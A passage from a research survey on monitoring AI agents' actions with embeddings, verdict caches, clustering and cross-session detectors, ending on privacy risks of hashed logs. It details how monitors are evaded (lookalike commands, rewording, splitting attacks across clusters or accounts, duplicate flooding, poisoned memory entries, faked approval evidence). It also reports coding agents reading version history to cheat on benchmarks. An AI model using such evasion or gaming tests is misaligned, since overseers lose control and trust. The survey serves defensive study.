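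Another approach is to describe an action in words before computing its embedding. *Raconteur* (2025) has a language model explain what a shell command does, then matches the explanation to standard descriptions of attack techniques. *GraftyVul* (2026) tested whether summaries or raw code worked better for recognising programs that do the same thing. Summaries scored higher when the programs were in different languages (0.989 against 0.903), but raw code scored higher when they were in the same language (0.913 against 0.855). Summaries may therefore be worth generating when an agent switches from a shell command to Python to attempt the same deletion.

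Removing details from commands before embedding them can make similar commands harder to distinguish. *CogTax* (2026), which classifies commands for teaching, tested embeddings of commands after removing case-specific details, so that the embeddings would reflect the operation and its options. If the folder name counts as such a detail, deleting `customers` and deleting `customers_tmp` are treated as the same action. *PASTRAL* combines embeddings of a command's text and of its syntax to look for unusual commands. It does not match commands against past attacks, on the grounds that suspicious commands are too varied to resemble each other.

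### How much rewording can an embedding survive?

Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* while developing a watermark for agents. The watermark slightly biases an agent's choices so that its owner can later prove that a log came from that agent. The bias at each step depends on a secret key, which the verifier must be able to recompute even if someone has reworded the log.

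The software embeds each observation (the text the agent receives from its surroundings) with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder. It assigns the observation to the nearest of four clusters and derives the step's key from the last three cluster labels, a secret and a session number. Moderate rewording preserved 90.6% of the keys. Rewording that used the published clusters to change the labels preserved 76.1%.

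These figures include steps the researchers did not reword, because they changed at most 25 observations in each run. A comparison key that used the exact text of the observation stayed the same at 47.4% of steps, so moderate rewording must have changed the text at the other 52.6%. The semantic keys changed at only 9.4% of steps, which means at least 82% of the reworded steps kept their semantic key. The same calculation for the deliberate rewording gives at least 54%.

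That is good stability for a small encoder, but four clusters are very coarse. With four clusters, three labels allow only 64 combinations, so an action memory built this way would constantly match unrelated actions. In a preliminary test with 58 rewordings, 97% kept their label with four clusters, 83% with sixteen and 93% with thirty-two. Finer clusters may therefore reduce stability only slightly, although the sample is too small to be sure. The study also reworded observations rather than actions, and it didn't test whether the keys separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

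### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Embeddings can miss a negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" has a similarity of 0.96 to one saying that it "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to encoders learning what words mean from the words around them, which are nearly the same in "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

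*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined cosine-similarity thresholds in software that checks agents. For each of 20 statements, it compared a faithful rewording with a small edit that reversed the meaning. In all 180 cases, across nine encoder configurations, the reversal changed the embedding less than the rewording did, so any threshold loose enough to accept the rewording would also have accepted the reversal.

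The comparison was unfair to the encoders, because the reversals kept most of the words and the rewordings kept very few. When the study balanced word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more than rewordings in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings do reflect the change in meaning, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it. The configurations' scores for distinguishing agreement from reversal ranged widely, from 0.44 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

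An overseer usually faces the unbalanced version, because lookalikes such as the `customers_tmp` clean-up tend to share more words with a blocked command than reworded repeats do.

### AgentTrust: reusing the nearest verdict

The second version of *AgentTrust*, from June 2026, tests what happens when an action memory reuses the verdict on the most similar past action. Yang divides dangerous actions into two types. Lexical threats, such as a command that erases the whole disk, contain a fixed piece of text that harmless actions almost never contain. Intent-dependent threats look like ordinary work, and the right verdict depends on where the data goes, how much of it there is or why the agent wants it.

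Fixed rules can catch lexical threats. To find out whether more rules would also catch the others, Yang wrote an additional set for cloud systems and deployment tools, on top of 170 existing rules. The test used 189 actions that Yang had not used to write the rules. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for six of the eight categories, and for all eight together:

| Category | Existing rules | With extra rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
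|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions and secrets | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build and deployment | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All eight categories | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The extra rules made no difference for packages, monitoring or databases. Yang concludes that no number of rules can improve the intent-dependent categories. But the extra rules added 13 points for network traffic and 12 for deployment, which the paper also classes as intent-dependent. These two categories probably contain some threats that can be recognised from their text. The argument is stronger for individual pairs of actions than for whole categories.

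Yang then tried a verdict cache on 98 intent-dependent cases. For each case, the software found the most similar stored action and returned its verdict. This was correct about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. Using MiniLM embeddings instead of the raw text didn't help.

A stricter threshold usually improves precision, because the memory answers only when it has a very close match. Here, no threshold made 95% of the reused verdicts correct, no matter how few cases the memory answered. The reason is that the data contains pairs of nearly identical actions with opposite verdicts:

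| Harmless action | Harmful action | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Send usage figures to the team's monitoring service | Send stored credentials to an attacker's server | Destination and content |
| Upload a finished program to approved storage | Upload secrets to the same storage | Content |
| Read 100 rows to answer a user's question | Copy the whole user table to an outside system | Amount and destination |
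| Read a password from a cluster to fix a fault | Read it with the same command to steal it | Purpose |
| Install a widely used package | Install a package with a similar name that runs an attacker's code | What the package does |

If the memory contains one member of a pair and is then queried with the other, the closest match is the wrong one. If anything, raising the similarity threshold makes this worse, because it discards the ordinary neighbours first and keeps the near-identical ones.

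The 58% isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy in ordinary traffic, because the collection deliberately includes these pairs and, with 98 cases, chance alone could move the figure by about ten points either way. Yang calls the result "one corpus, not a proof". But an attacker can make a harmful action look like a routine one, so an overseer can't count on such pairs being rare where they matter.

### Would a better encoder fix it?

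MiniLM is small and was the only neural encoder Yang tested. A larger one might do better on some of the pairs, but it couldn't on others. The two commands that read a password are identical, so every encoder gives them the same embedding and a similarity of 1. The harmful package differs from the real one mainly in the code it runs, which doesn't appear in the install command.

The text of the other pairs does differ, so a better encoder might distinguish them. The encoder's size is probably not the most important factor, given how well CmdCaliper's smallest model did. But the best configuration in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* would still rank about one reversal in five above a genuine agreement. Detecting a change of address also doesn't show whether the new address belongs to the company. A list of approved destinations is more useful for that.

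Developers could also train an encoder on lookalikes so that it learns to tell them apart. However, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that this kind of training makes an encoder worse at finding related texts in general, which is the main reason for using one here.

The system could also embed the user's request together with the action. This could separate even the two identical commands, if the request reveals the purpose. But the same dangerous action would then look less familiar whenever it followed a different request. Exact matching has a similar problem when the hash includes the situation.

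A better encoder would therefore probably raise the 58%, perhaps by a lot, but some of the errors would remain.

### Past cases as evidence

Yang's solution is to keep the search but stop reusing the verdict. The software retrieves the most similar past cases, called precedents, and gives them to a language model along with the new action. The model then produces a new verdict. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Even if a past upload to approved storage was harmless, the model can still detect secrets in the new upload.

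The benefit depends on which verdicts the memory stores:

| What the judge receives besides the action | Accuracy on the 98 cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Past cases with the correct verdicts | 79% |
| Past cases with a judge's own verdicts | 72% |
| Past cases on which two judges agreed | 84% |

Storing a judge's own verdicts as precedents barely helped because only 70% of them were correct. The incorrect ones were retrieved as misleading precedents, and accuracy in the monitoring category fell from 81% to 78%. Yang therefore stored a verdict only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had both reached it. The two judges agreed on 62% of cases, and 97% of the stored verdicts were correct.

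Agreement is an effective filter because two judges rarely make the same mistake by chance. Suppose one judge is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, their mistakes are independent, and a mistaken judge picks one of the three wrong verdicts at random. Both are right in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of cases, and both make the same mistake in 0.30 × 0.15 / 3 = 1.5%. They would agree on 61% of cases, and 98% of those verdicts would be correct, which is close to what Yang measured. But Anthropic makes both models, so they may well share some blind spots. An attack that fools both would enter the memory as a trusted precedent.

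The 84% is higher than the 79% that the judge reached with entirely correct precedents, which Yang calls the ceiling. The gap is only about five verdicts out of 98, so chance may explain it. The paper also reports no "dangerous leaks" under any of the four conditions, including the one without a memory. So the improvement seems to come from getting other verdicts right, such as giving a warning where the judge had wrongly asked for a review, rather than from stopping attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

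With this kind of memory, a judge still has to read every case that the rules leave open, and storing a precedent takes a second judge. In a simulated stream of 45,000 actions, the share that needed a judge fell from 50% to 44%, but only because the system turned some of the judge's verdicts on lexical threats into new rules. Accuracy on the intent-dependent cases rose from 71% to 80% as the memory filled up. The system never blocked a harmless action outright, but the simulation replayed verdicts that Yang had already measured, so these aren't 45,000 separate tests.

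Other systems also separate the search from the decision. SafeCache, from *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026), uses embeddings only to find a stored answer that might fit. Before deciding whether to reuse the answer, it checks conditions such as whose data the answer concerns and what the user has permission to do. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) proposes storing each judgement about an agent's work together with the state of that work, the question asked and the model that answered it. If any of these changes, the system can identify the outdated judgements. An overseer could use the same information to withdraw precedents based on an old policy.

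### MEMBRANE: storing the harmless case too

A memory that contains only attacks gives the judge no examples of harmless requests that look similar. As the memory grows, more ordinary requests resemble something in it. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each entry two parts, one stating when to block a request and the other describing similar requests to allow. In the running example, an entry might block any deletion that includes `/data/customers` but allow a clean-up of temporary copies.

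MEMBRANE writes each entry from a harmful and a harmless request that use the same approach. It labels the entry by the strategy behind the attack, such as persuasion, so that one entry can cover many topics. For each new request, it retrieves the entries with the highest cosine similarity. A language model discards those that don't apply, and a second model call uses the rest to make the decision.

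The researchers tested it on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with a harmless counterpart for each. They used 176 tasks of each kind and rewrote the harmful ones with six published attack methods. The ranges below cover the six methods:

| Guard | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks let through |
|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE | 7–14% | 1–53% |
| AGrail | 28–32% | 27–56% |
| GuardAgent | 52–53% | 9–36% |
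| ShieldAgent | 52–54% | 11–35% |
| TrustAgent | 73–85% | 0–15% |

MEMBRANE refused far fewer harmless tasks than the others and had the best combined score against every attack method. It was still weak against some attacks, letting through 53% of the tasks reworded to be persuasive. TrustAgent let through only 6% of those tasks but refused 85% of the harmless ones.

When the researchers removed the paired conditions from the entries, the average share of harmless tasks refused rose from 6% to 21%, while the share of harmful tasks let through fell from 26% to 19%. The conditions for allowing a request therefore reduce needless refusals, as intended, but they also let some attacks through. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack can do. An overseer might prefer the extra refusals when the action is a deletion that nobody can undo.

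MEMBRANE can also keep learning while in use. In one experiment, its memory started with no examples of persuasion attacks. By the end of a stream of these attacks, the share it let through fell from 74% to 35%, but the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 5% to 17%.

These figures don't transfer directly to an action memory, because MEMBRANE judges a whole task before the agent starts rather than each tool call. The harmless tasks also resemble the harmful ones by design, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

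### When the memory itself is wrong

An attacker can plant false entries in a memory that learns from experience. Choi and colleagues did this to MEMBRANE and tested it on requests to a chatbot. In one version, the attacker could only feed misleading examples into the normal learning process. In the other, the attacker could write entries directly into the memory.

False entries that described harmless requests as dangerous did the most damage. At a poisoning rate of 20%, enough of them got through the normal learning process to raise refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 15.4%. Writing false entries directly into memory raised refusals to 32.1%. False entries that described harmful requests as safe had almost no effect. The share of harmful requests let through was 2.1% before the attack and never exceeded 2.5%.

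The researchers say this is because the judge reads the entries only as background and can disregard them. A verdict cache lacks this protection, so if someone plants a false "allow" verdict in it, the next matching action goes through without further checks.

Choi and colleagues then multiplied the similarity scores of unvetted entries by 0.1. The planted entries no longer appeared in any search, and refusals returned to 10.8%. But this weight is so low that an unvetted entry ranks below almost every vetted one, however well it fits. Correct new entries would also be shut out, so they would become usable only as fast as people or other judges could vet them.

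## What can clustering reveal about behaviour across sessions and accounts?

The methods so far test whether a new action repeats an earlier one. Clustering helps show whether several records form a pattern together, even if none of them is a repeat or would be worth stopping alone.

Suppose forty agents, each working for a different account, each delete a different customer's folder on the same day. Any one of these deletions could be a routine account closure. The forty actions have unrelated hashes and different targets, and a search for similar past actions finds only other deletions that the overseer allowed. The only sign of trouble is the number of deletions. Clustering puts the forty records in one group, where software can count them. A person or a model still has to look at the group and decide whether there is a problem, because the company may be clearing out old accounts.

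Attackers have already divided work this way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the job into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

### Clustering at intervals

The best-known clustering method, k-means, works on a fixed collection of embeddings:

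1. Someone chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the software picks *k* starting points, called centroids.
2. The software assigns each record to the nearest centroid.
3. It moves each centroid to the average position of its records.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The aim is to make the total squared distance between the records and their centroids as small as possible:

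Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*(*i*)‖².

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of record *i* and *c*(*i*) is the centroid of its cluster.

Minimising this total favours large groups. If ten related risky records each have a squared distance of 1 from their current centroid, giving them their own centroid lowers the total by at most 10. Using that centroid to split a group of 100,000 routine records lowers it by 100, even if each record's squared distance falls by only 0.001. So k-means can keep dividing routine traffic into smaller clusters while the ten risky records stay hidden in a larger one.

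An overseer could run k-means every night or every week. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a weekly version for tracking events. It compares each cluster with the previous week's clusters and labels it new if none has a similarity of at least 0.5. The labels were often wrong, and the paper attributes this to comparing with only one earlier week rather than to k-means itself. An action memory with the same rule would treat a campaign that paused for a week as two unrelated ones.

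Delay is a bigger problem for an overseer, since a nightly clustering run can't stop a deletion made earlier that day. Mini-batch k-means is a compromise that updates the centroids from small batches of records instead of reclustering everything each time. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses it to follow changing topics in restaurant reviews. A language model then receives information only about the topics that changed most, because the whole history probably wouldn't fit into its input and it would tend to miss information in the middle. *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar division of work for live monitoring, in which software embeds and clusters texts as they arrive and a language model labels the clusters.

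### Finding patterns that nobody listed

Clustering after the event is still useful for learning what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) examined more than 63,000 actions by coding agents. A language model summarised each tool call in two short lines, leaving out project names. The software then embedded the summaries and plotted them in two dimensions.

Hodoscope doesn't force the points into fixed clusters. It compares how densely one group's actions, such as those of a particular model, fill each part of the map with how densely the other groups' actions do:

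Δ(*p*) = density of this group at *p* − average density of the other groups at *p*.

A reviewer starts where this difference is largest. In one comparison, 79 of a model's 4,006 actions formed a visible group. In these actions, the model looked through a project's version history, which contained the fixes it was supposed to work out. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these actions, it described the action as routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue.

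The problem in that comparison was already known, but Hodoscope also revealed a new one. In Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite missing code, the original code was still in the version history. After the maintainers removed it, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Following Hodoscope's suggested order, a reviewer would reach the first confirmed problem after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average in the three tests, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. In the third test, the reviewer would need 31 actions instead of 3 without the summaries, perhaps because actions from the same project ended up close together whatever their purpose.

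The method needs a comparison group, so a fault that all the models share equally won't stand out. Behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster, so Hodoscope would probably miss one deletion of the customers folder, the kind of event an ordinary action memory records.

Zhong and colleagues also added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several judging models. This helped two older models, but the share of cheating that GPT-5.4 mini caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest the examples may have drawn its attention away from other forms of cheating.

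### A monitor for live traffic

For their *Stateful Online Monitoring* paper, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that clusters conversations while agents are still working. It handles each new request or agent action in five steps:

1. A language model gives the conversation so far a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into an embedding.
3. The software finds the cluster with the nearest centroid. If the similarity is high enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centroid shifts slightly. Otherwise the software opens a new cluster.
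4. It stores the conversation and its score in the cluster, using a hash to leave out exact duplicates.
5. If the conversation is suspicious enough, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious material from different accounts, a second model call reads the conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

The number of clusters isn't fixed in advance, so even a rare pattern can get its own. The software also saves computation by comparing each new conversation with the cluster centroids instead of with every other conversation. With 100,000 stored conversations in 1,000 clusters, and 1,000 numbers in each embedding, this takes one million multiplications. Comparing the new conversation with every stored one would take 100 million, and comparing every pair of conversations for each new request would take about 5 trillion.

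To decide whether a cluster needs a closer look, the monitor adds up its highest suspiciousness scores. A simplified version of this rule shows why grouping can help. Suppose a conversation that belongs to an attack looks suspicious 20% of the time, and a harmless one 2% of the time. The software calls the second model when at least four conversations in a cluster look suspicious. If the conversations are independent, the chance of this for *n* conversations that each look suspicious with probability *p* is

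1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), for *i* = 0 to 3,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* conversations out of *n*.

| What the clusters contain | Chance of reaching the second model |
|---|---|
| 20 attack conversations in one cluster | 59% |
| The same 20, split equally between two clusters | 23% |
| 20 harmless conversations | 0.06% |
| 200 harmless conversations | 57% |

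A single attack conversation is ten times as likely to look suspicious as a harmless one. A cluster of 20 attack conversations is about a thousand times as likely to reach the second model as a cluster of 20 harmless ones. But most of this advantage depends on the clusters being the right size. If the attack splits into two clusters, its chance of reaching the second model falls by more than half, and a large harmless cluster reaches it almost as often as the attack does.

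### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks that split a harmful cybersecurity task across accounts so that each conversation looked like ordinary work. They hid these attacks among harmless conversations and compared the monitor with one that checked each conversation separately. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
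|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, so the attacker may already have completed part of the task. Clustering also made detection faster. In another comparison at 100 to 1, the slowest detections came after 25.4 harmful steps with clustering and 37.2 without it. In that setting, the monitor with clustering caught 85.0% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations. The single-conversation monitor had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

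The table doesn't clearly show the advantage shrinking as harmless traffic grows, since the advantage is 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 to 1 and about 11 at 100 to 1. Both monitors do catch fewer attacks in the larger stream, although part of that drop may come from the stricter limit on false refusals.

Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation. With a million harmless conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 wrongful refusals. A better judge than GPT-4.1 mini would probably reduce that number. It would also improve the single-conversation monitor, and it is hard to say which method would gain more.

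The extra delay was small for about 99% of requests, because the second model call is rare. The remaining requests took noticeably longer.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six testers then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They could see the scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker would normally have to guess.

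The testers found that a change in vocabulary could split related activity between neighbouring clusters, much as in the simplified example, and delay the review. They also found that ambiguous records could stay in a cluster too long and cause many false alarms.

To reduce splitting, the researchers made the monitor assign each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. To reduce false alarms, they made it remove exact duplicates from each cluster, rank the remaining conversations by suspiciousness and show the second model only the highest-ranked ones. The first change works against the second, because a wider set of clusters also brings in more harmless conversations. Since the monitor recognises duplicates by their hashes, it would still count slightly reworded copies of one odd request separately.

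The monitor was also useful against more than divided tasks. Testers trying to talk a model out of its rules often reused versions of the same attempt under different user IDs, and the monitor grouped these together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more activity within a single conversation helped only at first.

Some testers tried to mislead the second model with false evidence about earlier approvals. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). That is a good result against people who could see how it worked, but it still missed nearly one in five.

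### Magnet: counting what a user has obtained

Repeated records can give a cluster too much weight. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids this by recording which parts of a harmful task a user has already obtained. Experts first list these parts, which the paper calls capabilities, and specify which ones each type of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the agent's output and marks any listed capabilities it contains.

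Each session *j* therefore becomes a row of zeros and ones, *v*ⱼ. Magnet combines a user's rows with the logical operation OR:

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ.

A position in *V* is 1 if it is 1 in any session. If three sessions give 10000, 10000 and 00100, *V* is 10100, and the second session adds nothing. Magnet flags the user when *V* covers a chosen share of the capabilities needed for any one attack on the list.

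Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases. One judged each session separately. The other embedded all of a user's messages, kept the 20 closest to the descriptions of known attacks, and gave them to a language model. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
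| 20-message memory | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from looking across sessions. Magnet's recall is three points higher than the 20-message memory's, a difference of about five attacks if half the test cases were attacks.

The two differed more when the researchers flooded the history with copies of one session. They measured recall on 100 attacks:

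| Copies of the session | 20-message memory | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The memory's recall was higher at 15 copies than at the start, and higher than Magnet's, but it dropped sharply to 43% at 20 copies. The drop fits the size of the memory, since 20 copies of one message are enough to fill it. Magnet's score also moved by up to 11 points, although duplicates should not affect it, so some of the variation in both columns is probably chance or inconsistency in the language model. The memory's drop at 20 copies is still large enough to take seriously.

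An agent stuck in a loop could cause the same flood by accident. Removing exact copies by hash, as Brown and colleagues do, would defeat this test. Reworded copies would get past the hash, but Magnet should ignore them as long as the language model marks the same capability each time.

Dilution was less of a problem. When Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to the attacks, the three detectors' F1 scores changed little, although in their introduction they name dilution as a weakness of the 20-message memory.

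Magnet can find only attacks whose parts experts have already listed, so it would not have found the flaw in Commit0. It also tracks one user ID at a time, so someone who spreads the work over several accounts would have an incomplete record under each. The study covered only two kinds of harm.

Keeping entries indefinitely also risks flagging harmless users. Suppose an attack has five parts, Magnet flags users who have obtained three, and each harmless session has a 0.1% chance of producing any given part. If these events are independent, about 0.7% of harmless users would reach three parts after 100 sessions, but 74% would after 1,000. A long-running office agent could easily have that many sessions. Developers would need to let old entries expire, which would help an attacker who is willing to wait.

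Neither a cluster nor Magnet's record keeps the order of events, which AIRGuard uses to find risky sequences. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the normal order of tool calls from past runs and flags departures from it.

### Reading everything or remembering fifty messages

Models can now read very long inputs, so an overseer might skip the memory and give the judge the complete log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of attacks spread over many sessions. The benchmark has two sets of 54 cases, each with 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of which resemble attacks. In the second set, a language model reworded the sessions that a single-session judge had found suspicious.

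Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout. It read one session at a time, the full log or a memory with room for 50 entries:

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, reworded set | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Harmless cases resembling attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
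| 50-entry memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The fall from 26 to 14 is partly a result of how Azarafrooz made the second set, because a model reworded each session up to six times, stopping once the single-session judge no longer flagged it. More surprisingly, the full-log reader did just as badly, even though it had all the evidence and no case filled more than 15% of the text it could read at once. It missed six reworded attacks that the single-session judge caught. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few suspicious sessions look like noise among many that seem routine.

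This result disagrees with the Magnet study, which found that dilution had a small effect, but the two tests differ. Isak and Dressman added unrelated harmless sessions, while the reworded sessions here presented the harmful work as authorised, which probably makes the harm harder to detect.

The 50-entry memory admits a message only if its embedding is unusual for an agent with that job. When there are too many entries, it merges the pair with the smallest value of

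‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ‖² / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ),

where *w* measures how unusual an entry is. Very similar entries therefore tend to merge first, and of two pairs that are equally far apart, the more unusual pair merges sooner. Two exact copies have a distance of zero, so a flood of duplicates would collapse into very few entries. The 20-message memory in the Magnet study simply kept the highest-ranked messages, which made it much easier to fill.

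It isn't clear how much the merging helped in this benchmark. According to the paper, each attack contained only 22 to 40 messages, so a 50-place memory may rarely have filled up. The benefit may have come mainly from leaving out normal-looking messages, or from the different instructions the judge received with the memory.

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 54% to 86% for 19 catches out of 26, and 32% to 68% for 13 out of 26. Azarafrooz therefore warns readers to treat the results as directional, and notes that the judge and the rewording model were both versions of Claude. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a longer input makes a memory unnecessary.

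### Who is behind a cluster?

Ordinary embeddings may not place the parts of a divided task close together, because the parts can concern quite different subjects. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on thousands of divided harmful tasks so that it places parts of the same task close together. A second encoder, which they left unchanged, helps prevent false alarms about harmless requests on similar topics. On tasks not in the training data, TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate below 0.2%, without using account information.

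In a later test, however, neither TwinGate nor the clustering monitor stopped a single attack. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, adapted both to a setting with strict limits on false blocks. They designed the harmless requests to ask for the same things as the attacks, so attacks would probably be easier to detect in ordinary traffic. But the paper also proves that, in general, no analysis of the requests alone can distinguish unrelated people from one person who sends the same requests and combines the answers elsewhere.

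An overseer therefore needs other evidence to link accounts, such as payment details or verified identities, and collecting it would reduce every user's privacy. A company that watches only its own agents has an easier task because it can record who started each agent and which agents share a job.

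## What do stored hashes and fingerprints reveal about private content?

An agent's actions contain much of what its user would want to keep private, such as file names, email addresses, search terms and sometimes a password in a command. The amount grows as people give agents more work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. A full record of such an agent's actions would show much of what its user does all day.

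The operator's staff, including any insider with no good reason to look, can read an action memory. A thief may copy the table without getting any keys that the operator keeps elsewhere. A partner company may receive the records in a shared list of known attacks. A court may order the operator to hand over the records and the keys. A measure that stops a thief may therefore give no protection against an insider or a court.

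### How long providers keep flagged activity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the text of requests for safety monitoring, along with the scores that their classifiers give it:

| Provider and service | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer interface | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default |
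| Anthropic, consumer chats flagged for breaking its rules | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| The same flagged chats | Classifier scores | Up to 7 years |

OpenAI can keep its logs longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes similar exceptions for legal duties and safety investigations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the long periods for flagged chats. The scores can outlast the text by five years, so Anthropic may still have a record that it flagged someone when nobody can check what that person wrote.

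Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Exact hashes of these variations wouldn't match each other, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep the text instead. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log that they can't alter.

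Many banks and other regulated companies still found this hard to accept, so both providers are changing where the text is stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches for patterns across sessions and accounts and sends its flags to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity.

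OpenAI's terms exclude its interface for running agents from zero retention, and the interface stores the agent's working data until the customer deletes it. The terms also let OpenAI keep some customers' flagged content and have its staff read it, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

An overseer may want to remember a blocked action for longer than 30 days without keeping private text that long. An obvious compromise is to delete the text and keep its hash.

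### Guessing what is behind a hash

Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but anyone can run it forwards. Someone who has a stored hash can write down a possible action, hash it and see whether the two values agree. If there are *N* possible actions and a computer tests *g* of them a second, trying them all takes *N*/*g* seconds. A good graphics card can compute about ten billion SHA-256 hashes of short texts a second:

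| What the attacker has to guess | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Which of a million likely folders an agent deleted | 10⁶ | 0.0001 seconds |
| A US Social Security number | 10⁹ | 0.1 seconds |
| A ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | 1 second |
| A transfer to one of 10 million known accounts, of any amount up to €1 million | 10¹⁵ | 28 hours |
| A random 128-bit access key | 3 × 10³⁸ | about 10²¹ years |

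These times apply if the attacker knows everything else in the hashed text, such as the tool's name and the order of the fields. That is realistic for an insider or a partner, and for a thief if the software is open source.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has warned for years that hashing data doesn't make it anonymous. Its former chief technologist Ed Felten wrote in 2012 that reversing the hash of a Social Security number took less time than getting a cup of coffee. According to the FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), it now takes seconds.

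An attacker often needs only one guess. A manager who suspects that an employee's agent emailed a particular journalist can hash that action and look for it in the table. A long message in the same field would protect the employee, because the manager would have to guess every word of it.

Putting actions into a standard form before hashing them makes it easier to identify an action from its hash by trying every possible text. Suppose an action has 1,000 plausible targets, the agent could word it in 10,000 ways for each target, and the text includes the time of day to the millisecond. That gives 1,000 × 10,000 × 86,400,000 = 8.64 × 10¹⁴ possible texts, which take a day to try at 10 billion guesses per second. A standard form that drops the time and merges the wordings leaves only 1,000 possibilities, which take a ten-millionth of a second at the same rate.

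In terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, if *X* is the original text and *f*(*X*) its standard form, then

H(*X*) = H(*f*(*X*)) + H(*X* | *f*(*X*)).

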